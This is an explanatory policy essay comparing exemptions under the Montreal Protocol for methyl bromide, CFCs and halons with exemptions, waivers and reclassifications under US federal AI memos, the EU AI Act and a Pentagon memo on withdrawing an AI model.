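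The Pentagon's March 2026 memo on removing Claude allowed exemptions from the deadline only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The EU AI Act's *Article 46* lets national authorities make exceptions for high-risk AI systems, allowing a provider to supply one before finishing the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.

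| | Decision IV/25 | Pentagon memo | Article 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Health, safety or the functioning of society | Mission-critical activities that directly support national security operations | Exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, the environment, or key industry and infrastructure |
| Alternatives | None that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment | No viable alternative | No condition |
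| Limiting harm | All economically feasible steps to minimise use and emissions | A comprehensive risk mitigation plan | The system must already meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems |
| Existing supply | Stocks cannot meet the need | No condition | No condition |
| Who decides | The Parties, after expert review | The Pentagon's chief information officer | A national authority, which the European Commission can overrule |

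The memo's clause on need is narrower than the one in Decision IV/25. A military hospital could argue that its work is necessary for health, but would struggle to show that this work directly supports national security operations. The memo is vaguer about alternatives. Searching datasets by hand in Excel, as some staff did after losing Claude, was technically feasible, but it is unclear from the word "viable" whether a much slower method is good enough or how much extra cost a unit must accept.

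Article 46 has no clause on alternatives because it is meant to let a provider supply a system early, for a limited period. The authority must first conclude that the system already meets the Act's substantive requirements, so a hospital could not use the article to keep a diagnostic tool that an authority had withdrawn for failing them. The article also isn't designed for organisations that need more time to stop using a system, because it deals with bringing systems into use. Like the Act's other rules on high-risk systems, it will have little practical effect until the delayed requirements apply.

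Both the Act and the Montreal Protocol allow for emergencies. Under Article 46 of the Act, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system in an urgent case and request authorisation during or after its use. If the national authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the results. Under the Protocol, the Ozone Secretariat can authorise up to 20 tonnes of a chemical for an essential use between the Parties' annual meetings, after consulting TEAP. In 1997 the United States received three tonnes of a CFC in this way for sterile talc, a medical aerosol, according to UNEP's *Annex VI*.

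### Applying the test to three uses of AI

Suppose a regulator orders everyone to stop using a language model within three months because it sometimes ignores part of the text it receives. As the deadline approaches, a hospital asks to keep using it for two tasks, and a bank asks to keep using it for one.

The hospital uses the model for triage, sorting 1,000 referrals a week by urgency, which is necessary for health. Staff can sort 600 of these by hand, so only the other 400 have no alternative. A substitute model needs another eight weeks of testing. To minimise the danger, the hospital can have staff read the longest and most complicated letters, where the model is most likely to miss something, and check a sample of the rest. It should get an exemption for 400 simpler referrals a week for eight weeks, or 3,200 in all.

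The bank uses the model to screen card payments for fraud. Each month criminals attempt 10,000 fraudulent payments, averaging £100 each. The model stops 9,000 of them and the bank's old screening program stops 7,000, so going back to the old program would cost the bank £200,000 a month. A large bank can afford that loss, and the card payments society depends on would continue. The old program is therefore a feasible alternative, and the regulator should refuse the exemption. The answer might be different if the old program also blocked so many honest payments that customers could not buy food or pay their rent.

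The hospital also uses the model to write marketing copy for its private clinic. This use is neither necessary for health nor critical to society, so it fails the first condition. The regulator doesn't need to consider alternatives, even if every other model writes worse copy. The hospital would get an exemption for triage but not for marketing, even though it uses the same model for both.

The condition on existing stocks is harder to apply, because running a copy of a model does not use it up. The rule that an exemption permits supply without requiring it would matter more. If the hospital buys the model as a service, the exemption is useless unless the provider keeps the model running. The provider might prefer to shut it down rather than run it for 400 referrals a week.

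### Judging alternatives that keep improving

A CFC-free inhaler approved in 1996 could still do the same job in 2008. AI models change within months, which makes it much harder to decide whether a feasible alternative exists.

Suppose the withdrawn model correctly flags 95 of every 100 urgent referrals and the best substitute flags 91. If the regulator insists on equal quality, the hospital can keep the old model. If the regulator accepts any substitute that works, the hospital will miss four more urgent patients in every 100. Two months later, the substitute's provider releases a new version and reports that it flags 96. The hospital needs eight weeks to check this on its own referrals, and by then another version may be out. If the hospital restarts its tests for each new version, its exemption could continue indefinitely.

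The scores may also not reflect the reason for the withdrawal. A model that flags 95 urgent cases in an ordinary test may do much worse on the long letters that exposed its fault. The hospital should also compare the two models on those letters, where the danger is greatest and the substitute may already be safer.

One solution is to decide in advance how good a substitute has to be. If clerks used to flag 90 of every 100 urgent referrals and doctors considered that safe, the regulator could set the minimum at 90. The substitute that flags 91 would then be good enough, and the exemption would end once the hospital had confirmed the result. Later versions could improve the service without reopening the decision. The hospital would have reason to argue for a higher minimum, so the regulator should set it before anyone knows how the substitutes perform.

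The European Commission took a similar approach in April 2024, when it published criteria for essential uses of the most harmful chemicals. The criteria keep the core of the first two conditions of Decision IV/25. They require an alternative to be safer and to perform well enough for society to accept, but it need not perform as well as the original.

The substitute can meet a minimum based on average performance and still do badly for one group. It might flag 91% of urgent referrals overall but only 70% of those for children. If staff could not sort the children's referrals by hand, the regulator could limit the exemption to those referrals and require the hospital to move all the others to the substitute, much as the European Community planned to withdraw CFCs from one group of drugs at a time.

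## How exemptions are reviewed, renewed and widened

The Parties to the Montreal Protocol had a harder decision with methyl bromide than with inhalers for people with asthma, because most of those asking to keep it were farmers, whose need was easier to dispute. Farmers inject it into the soil before planting to kill worms, fungi and weeds, and millers use it against insects in buildings and stored food. Developed countries had to end these uses by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, but governments could request critical-use exemptions every year after that.

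### A looser test

At their 1997 meeting, the Parties set the 2005 date and adopted Decision IX/6, the test for critical uses. Under the older test for essential uses, a use had to be necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. Strawberry growing would have had difficulty meeting that test. The test in Decision IX/6 is instead whether losing methyl bromide would cause "significant market disruption", and the government seeking the exemption makes that judgment itself.

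The decision does not define market disruption. Suppose 1,000 growers supply a country with strawberries, and 50 of them farm difficult soil and would lose a fifth of their crop without the fumigant. National supply would fall by only 1%, which shoppers would hardly notice, but some of the 50 might go out of business. A government would refuse the exemption if it judged disruption by the national supply, but might grant it if it considered the effect on those growers.

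The conditions on alternatives, emissions and existing stocks are close to the older ones, but Decision IX/6 also requires applicants to show that someone is making a proper effort to develop alternatives and get them approved.

The wording would matter a great deal in an AI phaseout. A software company whose only product relied on a withdrawn model could claim that its customers faced market disruption, even if the product wrote advertising copy. Its request would fail the essential-use test.

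### One request from start to finish

Canada's request for 2025 shows how the yearly review works. It concerned a nursery on Prince Edward Island that grows young strawberry plants, and TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) describes most of the steps:

1. Growers apply to their own government and explain how much they need and why alternatives won't work. In the United States, growers' associations applied to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).
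2. The government decides whether to nominate the use. Nominations for 2025 were due around 24 January 2024, and Canada asked for 2.85 tonnes.
3. TEAP's methyl bromide committee reviews the nomination. It met in Ho Chi Minh City in March 2024, put questions to Canada and recommended the full amount in May.
4. The Parties take the decision at their yearly meeting, usually in the autumn.
5. The government licenses the purchase, and by 1 February after the year of use it reports how much users bought, used and had left. For 2023, Canada reported that growers had used all 4.65 tonnes allowed and had no stocks.

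The committee can recommend less than a government asks for, or declare that it cannot assess a request without more information. It starts from the last approved amount. It also uses standard assumptions, for example about doses, to treat countries alike. It can change these assumptions only with the Parties' approval. Members declare their interests every year.

The process takes about a year from nomination to the first permitted use, and longer if counted from the grower's application. That was tolerable for crops planted on a fixed calendar. The regulator in the earlier hospital example gave everyone three months to stop using a model, so it would have to complete the same steps within weeks.

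### The 2004 meeting and the US court ruling

The exemption process nearly failed in its first round of requests. The Parties could not agree on exemptions for 2005 at their regular meeting in November 2003, so they held the treaty's first extraordinary meeting in Montreal in March 2004.

The main difficulty was the size of the US request. Developed countries had been required to cut their methyl bromide consumption to 30% of the 1991 level by 2003, which left the United States about 7,700 tonnes a year. For 2005, the first year of the ban, it eventually asked for 10,754 tonnes, which would have entitled American growers to more than the country was allowed to produce and import just before the ban.

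The delegates allowed the United States to use 8,942 tonnes in 2005, but only 7,659 of those could be newly made or imported, and the rest had to come from stocks. A later meeting raised the total to 9,553 tonnes. The March meeting also required governments making future requests to submit a plan for ending critical uses, report their stocks and, in TEAP's summary, avoid any increase in consumption "except for unforeseen circumstances".

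The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, then sued EPA, arguing that the agency had allowed more new production of methyl bromide than the Parties' decisions permitted, given how much American companies already had in storage. In August 2006, in *NRDC v. EPA*, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the group. The judges held that although the United States had ratified the treaty, the Parties' later decisions were political commitments between governments, not law that an American court could enforce. They thought that letting an international meeting make binding US law without Congress would raise constitutional problems.

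The United States remained under international pressure after the ruling. It reported acquiring 7,613 tonnes for critical uses in 2005, just under the limit for new supply, and it kept submitting requests for review. But Americans who thought their government was too generous with exemptions could not use the Parties' decisions to challenge it in court. An international agreement on AI withdrawals would face the same problem if its members set exemptions through later decisions that national law did not make binding.

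### From 16,050 tonnes to four

Governments submitted more than 140 nominations for 2005, totalling about 18,700 tonnes. The Parties approved 16,050 tonnes, or 86%. The table gives the approved amounts for selected years, based on TEAP's figures.

| Year | Developed countries (tonnes) | Developing countries (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | – | 16,050 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | – | 6,990 |
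| 2011 | 2,343 | – | 2,343 |
| 2014 | 484 | – | 484 |
| 2015 | 412 | 333 | 745 |
| 2017 | 35 | 255 | 290 |
| 2020 | 34 | 55 | 89 |
| 2023 | 34 | 19 | 53 |
| 2024 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The total rose by 54% in 2015 because the ban in developing countries began that year, and Argentina, China and Mexico received exemptions for the first time. Their use of methyl bromide had not increased. They had already replaced 91.5% of it, largely with outside funding, but now needed permission for the rest, which had previously been legal. The Parties approved 66% of what the three countries requested, which was stricter than their treatment of developed countries ten years earlier. The only other rise came in 2023, when South Africa received 19 tonnes after a year without an exemption.

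Some countries' exemptions ended much sooner than others'. The European Community had an exemption for 4,393 tonnes in 2005 and none by 2009. The United States started with more than twice as much and received its last exemption for 2016. Its request for 3.24 tonnes the following year failed.

The exemption for Canada's strawberry nursery lasted longest. In nine of the ten years from 2011 to 2020, the Parties approved the same amount for it, 5.261 tonnes of methyl bromide. Growers elsewhere had replaced methyl bromide, but the provincial government did not accept the other main fumigants because it was worried about groundwater. Raising the plants without soil was expensive and hard to do on a large scale. Canada eventually adopted a plan to reduce its requests in steps and stop making them by 2026.

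It seems to have succeeded. TEAP (2026) reports that the last nomination arrived in 2025 and that the phaseout of critical uses is complete. Governments normally nominate a use a year ahead, so the last permitted fumigation may have taken place in 2026. The exemptions continued for about 20 years after the ban took effect in developed countries.

### Testing the charge of exemption creep

The total amount exempted fell every year except 2015 and 2023, and the US exemption fell every year. A few countries' exemptions did grow from one year to the next, such as Israel's, which rose from 880 tonnes in 2006 to 967 in 2007, but these increases were small compared with the overall decline. The amounts therefore don't show the exemption creep that critics often warn of, in which exempted use grows in amount, duration or scope beyond the grounds on which it was first allowed.

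The amount first permitted was a bigger problem than later growth. The countries that reported their use for 2005 had permission for about 16,040 tonnes and used about 11,540, or 72%. The European Union used only 58% of its allowance. Some users may have found alternatives sooner than expected, but governments had asked for more than growers turned out to need. The review caught only part of the excess.

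From 2005 to 2024 the Parties approved roughly 62,000 tonnes, more than four-fifths of it for the first five years. Canada's strawberry nursery is the obvious example of an exemption that nobody seemed able to end, yet it received roughly 120 tonnes over two decades, less than five days' worth of the US exemption for 2005. A reviewer with limited time would have prevented more harm by questioning the large early requests than by pursuing the last small one.

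The figure stayed nearly the same for ten years, which suggests that Canada's yearly review had become routine. The committee asked about alternatives each time, but the obstacle was a provincial rule that neither the committee nor the growers could change. An exemption of this kind can continue indefinitely unless the government that maintains the obstacle also has to justify it.

The scope of critical uses narrowed as nominations fell from 140 to one. But scope widened through the definition of quarantine treatment, which the treaty does not restrict and which therefore needs no exemption. The United States is the only Party that classifies soil fumigation for nursery plants this way. Other countries treated it as an ordinary use and phased it out. In 2009 TEAP put this American use at up to 1,476 tonnes, about a third of the country's critical-use exemption that year. Canada spent two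 decades justifying a few tonnes for a nursery, while American nurseries used hundreds of times as much without yearly review.

### A bridge or a delay

Defenders of the exemptions can point out that they gave growers time to test other fumigants, change their methods and wait for regulators to approve new products, and that critical use then ended. TEAP's committee sometimes recommended granting part of a request for methyl bromide even where alternatives existed, because growers needed time to adopt them. The prospect of exemptions also probably made it easier for governments to accept the 2005 date, since they adopted both at the same meeting.

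The critics do not deny that use fell. The sociologist Brian Gareau argued in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that the treaty had shifted from the precaution that drove the CFC phaseout towards protecting particular industries. He put much of the blame on the United States for defending California's strawberry growers. In 2005 the economists DeCanio and Norman, who also studied the inhaler exemptions, criticised the economic case for critical uses. They argued that higher costs for some growers do not by themselves make an alternative infeasible or disrupt a market.

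Europe's experience supports the critics. Spain and Italy also grew strawberries and tomatoes on fumigated soil, yet the European Community ended its exemptions eight years before the United States did. Soils, pests and pesticide rules differ between regions, so American growers may not have been able to move as fast. But Europe's earlier exit makes it hard to believe that they needed 9,553 tonnes in 2005, particularly as they used only 7,170. The exemptions did give users time to switch, but the Parties granted them for longer and in larger amounts than most users needed.

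### Uses the ban never covered

Methyl bromide is still used on a large scale. The treaty does not restrict its use for quarantine or pre-shipment treatment. Quarantine treatment kills pests that a country is trying to keep out or contain. Exporters carry out pre-shipment treatment just before dispatch to meet official requirements. For example, an importing country might accept a shipload of logs only after fumigation.

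| | Critical uses | Quarantine and pre-shipment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in 2024 | 3.9 tonnes approved | About 8,000 tonnes consumed |
| Limit | Set by the Parties each year | None |
| Expert review of each request | Yes | No |
| End date | Ended after the last nomination in 2025 | None |

The unrestricted uses were about 2,000 times as large as the restricted one. At 8,000 tonnes a year, they consume more methyl bromide in eight years than the Parties approved for critical uses in total between 2005 and 2024. TEAP estimates that 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year escape into the air from quarantine and pre-shipment treatment. Atmospheric methyl bromide fell while countries phased out the controlled uses, but since 2019 the decline has slowed or stopped.

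The exclusion had a good reason, since a foreign beetle can destroy forests or crops, and a country that finds one in a cargo can't wait a year for permission to fumigate. The argument is much weaker for pre-shipment treatment. TEAP's *2026 Progress Report* (2026), a presentation to governments, put this use at about 3,000 tonnes and stated that virtually all of it has effective alternatives, such as heat, cold and other gases. Under the critical-use rules, the committee would have recommended against an exemption on that finding. Because those rules don't cover pre-shipment treatment, TEAP could only suggest that the Parties consider limits. It also noted that many Parties confuse the two categories in their reports.

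Some countries have reduced these uses without any treaty obligation. New Zealand cut its use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024 by switching to another fumigant for logs in ships' holds, stripping bark and capturing gas that would have escaped. Part of the reduction only moved fumigation abroad, because some logs are now treated with methyl bromide on arrival in India. Japan has narrowed its exempt uses without new technology by regularly reviewing its list of quarantine pests and removing some of them, so that fewer cargoes need treatment.

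Feedstocks are the treaty's other large exclusion. Countries reported 1,947,949 tonnes of ozone-depleting feedstock in 2024, including a small related category called process agents. About half was HCFC-22, which is used mainly to make heat-resistant plastics. Weighted by how much ozone each chemical could destroy, feedstock production more than doubled between 1998 and 2022, and in 2024 it was still nearly twice the 1998 level.

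The chemical reaction uses up most feedstock before it can reach the air, so these tonnages are not comparable with those for a fumigant. TEAP describes the emissions as relatively minor to insignificant, depending on how well factories contain them. But even at the 0.5% rate that governments originally assumed, emissions would exceed 9,700 tonnes a year, and the rate seems to be far higher for some chemicals. TEAP's model of emissions of halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, matches atmospheric measurements if about 26% of the amount made as feedstock escapes.

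### Waivers and extensions for government AI

US federal agencies have been through a comparable process with AI. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued a memo called *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, numbered M-24-10. It introduced minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety, such as impact assessments and independent evaluation. Agencies had to have these safeguards in place by 1 December 2024 or stop using any system that lacked them.

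Agencies could avoid the deadline if OMB granted an extension of up to a year or if their own chief AI officer waived a particular safeguard. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) required agencies to report both extensions and waivers.

By mid-December agencies had identified 227 uses of AI that affected rights or safety, and 206 of them (91%) had an extension, according to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* from the CIO Council, a body of the agencies' chief information officers. In reviewing extensions, OMB considered why an agency had missed the deadline, how it would limit the risks in the meantime, and whether switching the system off would interrupt critical government work. The council's *AI in Action* page described the extensions as granted "in select cases".

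Systems given extensions often had some safeguards already. By then agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%, so many were probably missing only one or two requirements. The agencies had also had just eight months to prepare. Even so, a rule that exempts nine in ten systems on its first day in effect postpones its deadline. The initial exemptions were very large, as they were for methyl bromide, but OMB published the number of extensions without a comparable account of how much each agency needed.

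In April 2025 the new administration replaced the memo with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which moved the deadline for every agency. It merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI, which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as rights, health or access to public services. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the safeguards, and had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply. Even an agency with the longest extension under the old memo gained another four months.

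The written rules for waivers stayed strict. To waive a safeguard, the chief AI officer must state in writing, for each system, that the safeguard would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate the decision, must confirm each waiver every year, and must tell OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking one. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) repeats the duty to report waivers.

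Unlike both of the Montreal Protocol's tests, these conditions don't mention alternatives. A benefits office could get a waiver because stopping its AI system would disrupt payments, without having to show that no other system or manual procedure could make them. It also wouldn't have to look for a substitute before renewing the waiver. The memo also exempts pilot projects from the minimum safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them and they are limited in size and duration, though it sets no maximum for either. Pilots must still apply the safeguards where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible.

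### Leaving the high-impact category

Hardly any agency was using a waiver when the 2026 deadline arrived. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported on a survey of 28 agencies and found that the Department of Energy was one of the few using one. The waiver covered a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the department did not class as high-impact, so the tool probably didn't need one. There seems to be no official count of waivers.

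Some agencies did stop using systems. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported safeguards for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast scans, and retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its inventory showed that an independent review was incomplete. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

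Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which meant the safeguards no longer applied. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records-management system, and the Department of Energy with two uses, among them Microsoft's Copilot assistant. These changes may well have been right, since an office assistant rarely makes decisions about anyone's rights. But an agency that can either request a waiver or reclassify a system has good reason to reclassify, because that involves less paperwork and no yearly renewal.

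The change of label was already common before the deadline, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026). Agencies publish yearly lists of their AI uses without permanent reference numbers, so the researchers matched entries by name and description, partly by computer and partly by hand. They followed 272 uses that agencies had classed in 2024 as affecting rights or safety.

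| Classification in 2025 | Number of uses | Written reason required |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 228 | No |
| Presumed high-impact, but judged not to be | 16 | Yes |
| Not high-impact | 28 | No |

In all, 44 uses, or 16%, left the top category, so agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for them. Agencies gave no explanation for 18 of the 28 uses that moved straight to "not high-impact". Where agencies had to give a reason, they often used stock wording. The Department of Justice used the same sentence, which restates the official definition, for all 32 of its entries in the middle category. One of these was LexisNexis Accurint, whose outputs the department had described in identical words the year before, when the tool counted as affecting rights.

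Agencies also disagreed about PATTERN, a tool that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend. The Federal Bureau of Prisons did not class it as high-impact in 2025, but another office in the same department did.

Das and colleagues worked only from what agencies published, so they can't tell how many of the 44 changes were mistaken. Some systems may have changed, and the new category was not identical to the old ones. Still, the finding resembles how American nurseries were treated under the Montreal Protocol. In both cases the formal exemption came with conditions and a yearly check, and moving a use into another category avoided both.

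### Military and national-security uses

The largest exclusions from AI rules concern defence. Neither US memo covers AI that forms part of a national security system, though other policies apply, such as a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. Intelligence agencies don't have to apply the minimum safeguards to high-impact AI. Neither they nor the Pentagon has to publish an inventory of individual uses, so outsiders have no list to check for unsafe systems that are still running.

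The 2024 memo at least required agencies, including the Pentagon, to publish how many AI uses they had left out of their inventories, how many of those affected rights or safety, and whether they complied with the safeguards. The list of duties at the start of OMB's guidance for 2025 no longer includes such totals.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a police force, the Act still covers the police version. A military system also comes under the Act if someone later uses it for civilian work.

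One reason for such exclusions is that a public list of military AI systems would help an enemy find weak points. Another is that a civilian regulator may not be able to judge what a commander needs. But a defence ministry uses AI to summarise reports and write software as well as to choose targets, and an exclusion for the whole ministry covers all of these uses, even though withdrawing the office tools would seldom endanger a military operation. The quarantine exclusion was also justified by an urgent need, but it covered thousands of tonnes of replaceable use as well.

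By contrast, the exemption rule in the Pentagon's own order to remove Claude shows that a military organisation can plan to assess uses one by one when it wants to, even if the public never sees the results.

### Who grants exemptions, for how long and who sees them

| Exemption or exclusion | Who grants it | Duration | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical use of methyl bromide | The Parties, after expert review | Usually one year | The use, the amount and the experts' reasons |
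| Quarantine and pre-shipment | Nobody; the treaty excludes it | No end date | National totals |
| Extension under the 2024 US memo | OMB, at the agency's request | Up to one year | The number granted and entries in the inventories |
| Waiver under the 2025 US memo | The agency's own chief AI officer | No end date, but yearly confirmation | A summary with reasons |
| Reclassification as not high-impact | The agency | Until the agency changes it | The new label, often without a reason |
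| US national-security systems | Nobody; the memos exclude them | No end date | No list of individual uses |
| Military systems in the EU | Nobody; the Act excludes them | No end date | Nothing under the Act |

Methyl bromide use fell fastest where an outside body made the decisions, permissions expired automatically and the reasons were public. This doesn't prove that the review caused the fall, because better alternatives also arrived and governments may have excluded quarantine use because it was hard to replace. But pre-shipment treatment also has alternatives, and no reviewer has been able to end it.

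The expiry date would be the easiest part for a regulator withdrawing an AI system to copy. If the hospital in the earlier example has an exemption to sort 400 referrals a week with the old model for eight weeks, the exemption should then lapse unless the hospital applies again. Any renewal should also be based on how much the hospital actually used the model. Suppose its staff have become faster at sorting by hand, so it sent the model only 250 referrals a week, and it now asks for four more weeks. Based on actual use, the regulator would allow 1,000 referrals over those weeks, instead of the 1,600 it would allow based on the last approval.

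If unused referrals reduce the hospital's next allowance, it has an incentive to use all of its current one. The regulator can weaken that incentive by letting the hospital ask for more referrals at short notice in an emergency, and by checking a sample of cases to see whether staff could have handled them.

Changes of category need the same treatment as exemptions. If the hospital decides that its model now only "supports administration" and no longer sorts patients, someone outside the hospital should compare what the model did before and after the change. The regulator could require a specific written reason and keep the old restrictions in force until it accepts that reason.

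Secret uses can still be reviewed, though not in public. A security-cleared official from outside the unit requesting the exemption could apply the same test, set an expiry date and publish only the number of exemptions granted, renewed and refused. An enemy would learn very little from a figure such as 12 renewals, but a legislature could see whether the number was falling.

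## Stockpiles and copies that outlast a ban

An exemption lets factories make a banned chemical for a particular use, but some users never need one because they or their suppliers stockpiled enough before the ban. The Montreal Protocol limits production and imports, so companies could keep selling what they had made before the deadline unless a national law stopped them.

A stockpile of this kind can help a phaseout or delay it. Suppose a miller uses 10 tonnes of methyl bromide a year, and her supplier has 30 tonnes in storage for her when production ends. She can keep her mill running for three years while she tests heat treatment or another gas. But she can also ignore the problem until the stockpile runs out and then ask for an exemption, arguing that she has no alternative.

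### The American methyl bromide stockpile

When the ban took effect in January 2005, American companies held almost 13,000 tonnes of methyl bromide. EPA's *Methyl Bromide* gives the stock at the end of each year. The last column below shows how much the Parties exempted for American critical uses in the following year, according to TEAP.

| End of year | Stock (tonnes) | Exemption for the following year (tonnes) |
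|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 16,422 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2004 | 12,994 | 9,553 |
| 2005 | 9,974 | 8,082 |
| 2006 | 7,941 | 6,749 |
| 2007 | 6,458 | 5,356 |
| 2008 | 4,271 | 4,262 |
| 2009 | 3,064 | 3,235 |
| 2010 | 1,803 | 2,055 |
| 2011 | 1,249 | 994 |
| 2012 | 627 | 562 |
| 2013 | 357 | 442 |
| 2014 | 158 | 377 |

From the end of 2004 to the end of 2008, companies always had more methyl bromide in storage than the next year's entire exemption. The stock at the start of 2005 could have supplied exempted growers on its own for about 17 months. But most of what they used was newly produced, and the stock took ten years to run down.

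The stock also made American use look smaller than it was. The 7,170 tonnes that the United States reported using in 2005 seem to have come entirely from new supply, since growers had acquired 7,613 tonnes and had 443 left. The stock also shrank by 3,020 tonnes that year. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Has Been Stockpiling Banned Pesticide* put total American use at more than 23 million pounds, or about 10,400 tonnes, of which growers without an exemption used about 1,100. The gap between permitted and actual use in 2005 was therefore probably much narrower than in the official figures. For the same reason, TEAP warns that a smaller exemption doesn't prove that growers have switched to something else.

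### Whether to use the stock first

Under the Parties' test for critical uses of methyl bromide, a country should allow new production only if existing stocks can't supply enough. NRDC, the environmental group that sued EPA, took this to mean that companies had to use up the stock before anyone made more. That would have reduced total emissions, because a tonne from storage does as much damage as a new one. The group's expert estimated that the new methyl bromide allowed for 2005 would cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer, according to Randolph and Edwards (2006), in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

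For two years NRDC had to argue without knowing the size of the stockpile. EPA had the figure but withheld it because the companies considered it confidential, as NRDC complained in its 2004 lawsuit for the data. EPA published the figure in September 2006, after the companies dropped their lawsuits to keep it secret. By then the court had ruled on the exemptions, and the Parties had approved three years of American requests without seeing the figure.

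EPA defended the stock as a "cushion" against a sudden shortage. The United States had only one methyl bromide producer, and an accident at its plant could have left growers with none at planting time. A manager at that producer, Chemtura, told the Los Angeles Times that agriculture needed at least a year's reserve, while NRDC thought a couple of months' supply was enough. The European Union used its stock before allowing new production, but it gave up little by doing so because it had only 216 tonnes at the start of 2005, about a sixtieth of the American stock.

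In December 2007 EPA adopted a formula for the reserve. It assumed that imports would take 15 weeks to arrive after a breakdown and that the breakdown would come in the busiest season. EPA applied the formula to 2010 as follows:

| Step | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January 2009 | 4,271 |
| Minus the fall in the stock during 2009 | 1,207 |
| Minus the reserve for a breakdown | 2,036 |
| Available for critical uses in 2010 | 1,028 |

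The reserve was 63% of a year's exempted use. In 2005, the same share would have been about 6,000 tonnes, less than half of what companies held at the time. EPA had good reason to want a reserve, but its own method does not justify one as large as the 2005 stock.

### How the stock allowances worked

EPA controlled sales from the stock with permits called critical stock allowances. A company needed one for each kilogram of old methyl bromide it sold for a critical use. EPA set the number of allowances each year. From 2006 it issued more than the Parties' decisions required and cut new production to match. For 2010 it issued allowances for the 1,028 tonnes in the calculation and let companies make or import 1,956 tonnes.

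Growers without an exemption could buy old methyl bromide freely, because the allowances covered only sales to critical users. A grower whose exemption request had failed could therefore keep fumigating. Nothing kept the reserve in storage for an emergency either, as critics told EPA.

The allowances also didn't require anyone to sell. EPA reported in the Federal Register in 2013 that companies typically left a third to a half of their allowances unused, even though growers bought all the new methyl bromide. Some distributors kept their stock for regular customers or for later use. Regional distributors also held part of the stock in the Southeast, far from California, where 91% of exempted use by then took place.

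EPA concluded that none of the 627 tonnes of methyl bromide left at the end of 2012 was available to critical users in practice. It allowed the full 562 tonnes of new production for 2013, even though the stockpile was larger than that. It also dropped the requirement for allowances because it feared the old stock would otherwise stay in storage indefinitely.

EPA used pesticide law to restrict the other buyers. It removed most non-critical soil uses from the product labels and set end dates for the last seven, the latest in December 2014. Unlike a production ban, those rules limited the use of methyl bromide regardless of when it was made.

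### Stocks that nobody reports

The United States counted its stock, but less is known about stocks elsewhere. TEAP estimated in 2024 that other countries might hold about 1,000 tonnes for uses the treaty controls, more than 250 times what the Parties exempted for that year. The estimate is rough because countries have to report stocks only if they apply for critical-use exemptions. Developing countries do not have to report what they stored before their own ban in 2015, and some cannot count it reliably.

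A country that never applied for an exemption may therefore appear to have finished its phaseout while its farmers are still using up old cylinders of methyl bromide, and it may apply for an exemption when those run out. Old cylinders can also leak, and unwanted ones need safe disposal. TEAP has suggested that every country holding methyl bromide should report it, but accepts that trade and emergencies require some reserve.

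### Halons and aircraft

Developed countries stopped producing halons, which are fire-fighting gases, in 1994. Since then, users have met their remaining needs with gas recovered from old equipment. The most important halon is halon 1301, which protects aircraft engines and cargo holds. The world's total supply, in cylinders and installed systems, is called the halon bank.

The bank is running out sooner than experts expected, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026).

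| Year of estimate | Available halon 1301 (tonnes) | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 15,500 | 2036–2056 |
| 2018 | 12,500 | 2032–2054 |
| 2022 | 7,620 | 2030–2049 |
| 2026 | 4,170–8,592 | 2031–2039 |

The bank still contains about 31,000 tonnes, but most of it is not for sale. More than half is in Japan, and much of the rest is in military and industrial systems that will stay in service for years. When these systems leak or go off, their owners refill them from the available supply, so that supply shrinks much faster than the bank as a whole. New aircraft need roughly another 175 tonnes a year.

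Old ships have supplied less halon than expected. A 2015 estimate put the amount shipbreakers could recover at 200 to 300 tonnes a year, but Bangladesh and India reported only 22 tonnes over the last three years. Shipowners often remove the valuable cylinders before scrapping a ship and keep them as spares for their other vessels, and thieves take some on the way to the yard. Companies have also destroyed halon to earn carbon credits, a concern the Parties mentioned in a 2025 decision.

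No aircraft manufacturer has approved a replacement for halon in cargo holds, and the panel expects no other new substance for at least ten years. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, had wanted new aircraft designs to stop using halon there from about 2024. In 2025 its assembly asked for a proposal for a new date. It also encouraged governments to consider an essential-use exemption, which could restart halon production about 40 years after developed countries ended it. The panel thinks the exemption procedure may need to change first, because a single country can't work out each year how much halon international aviation will need from it.

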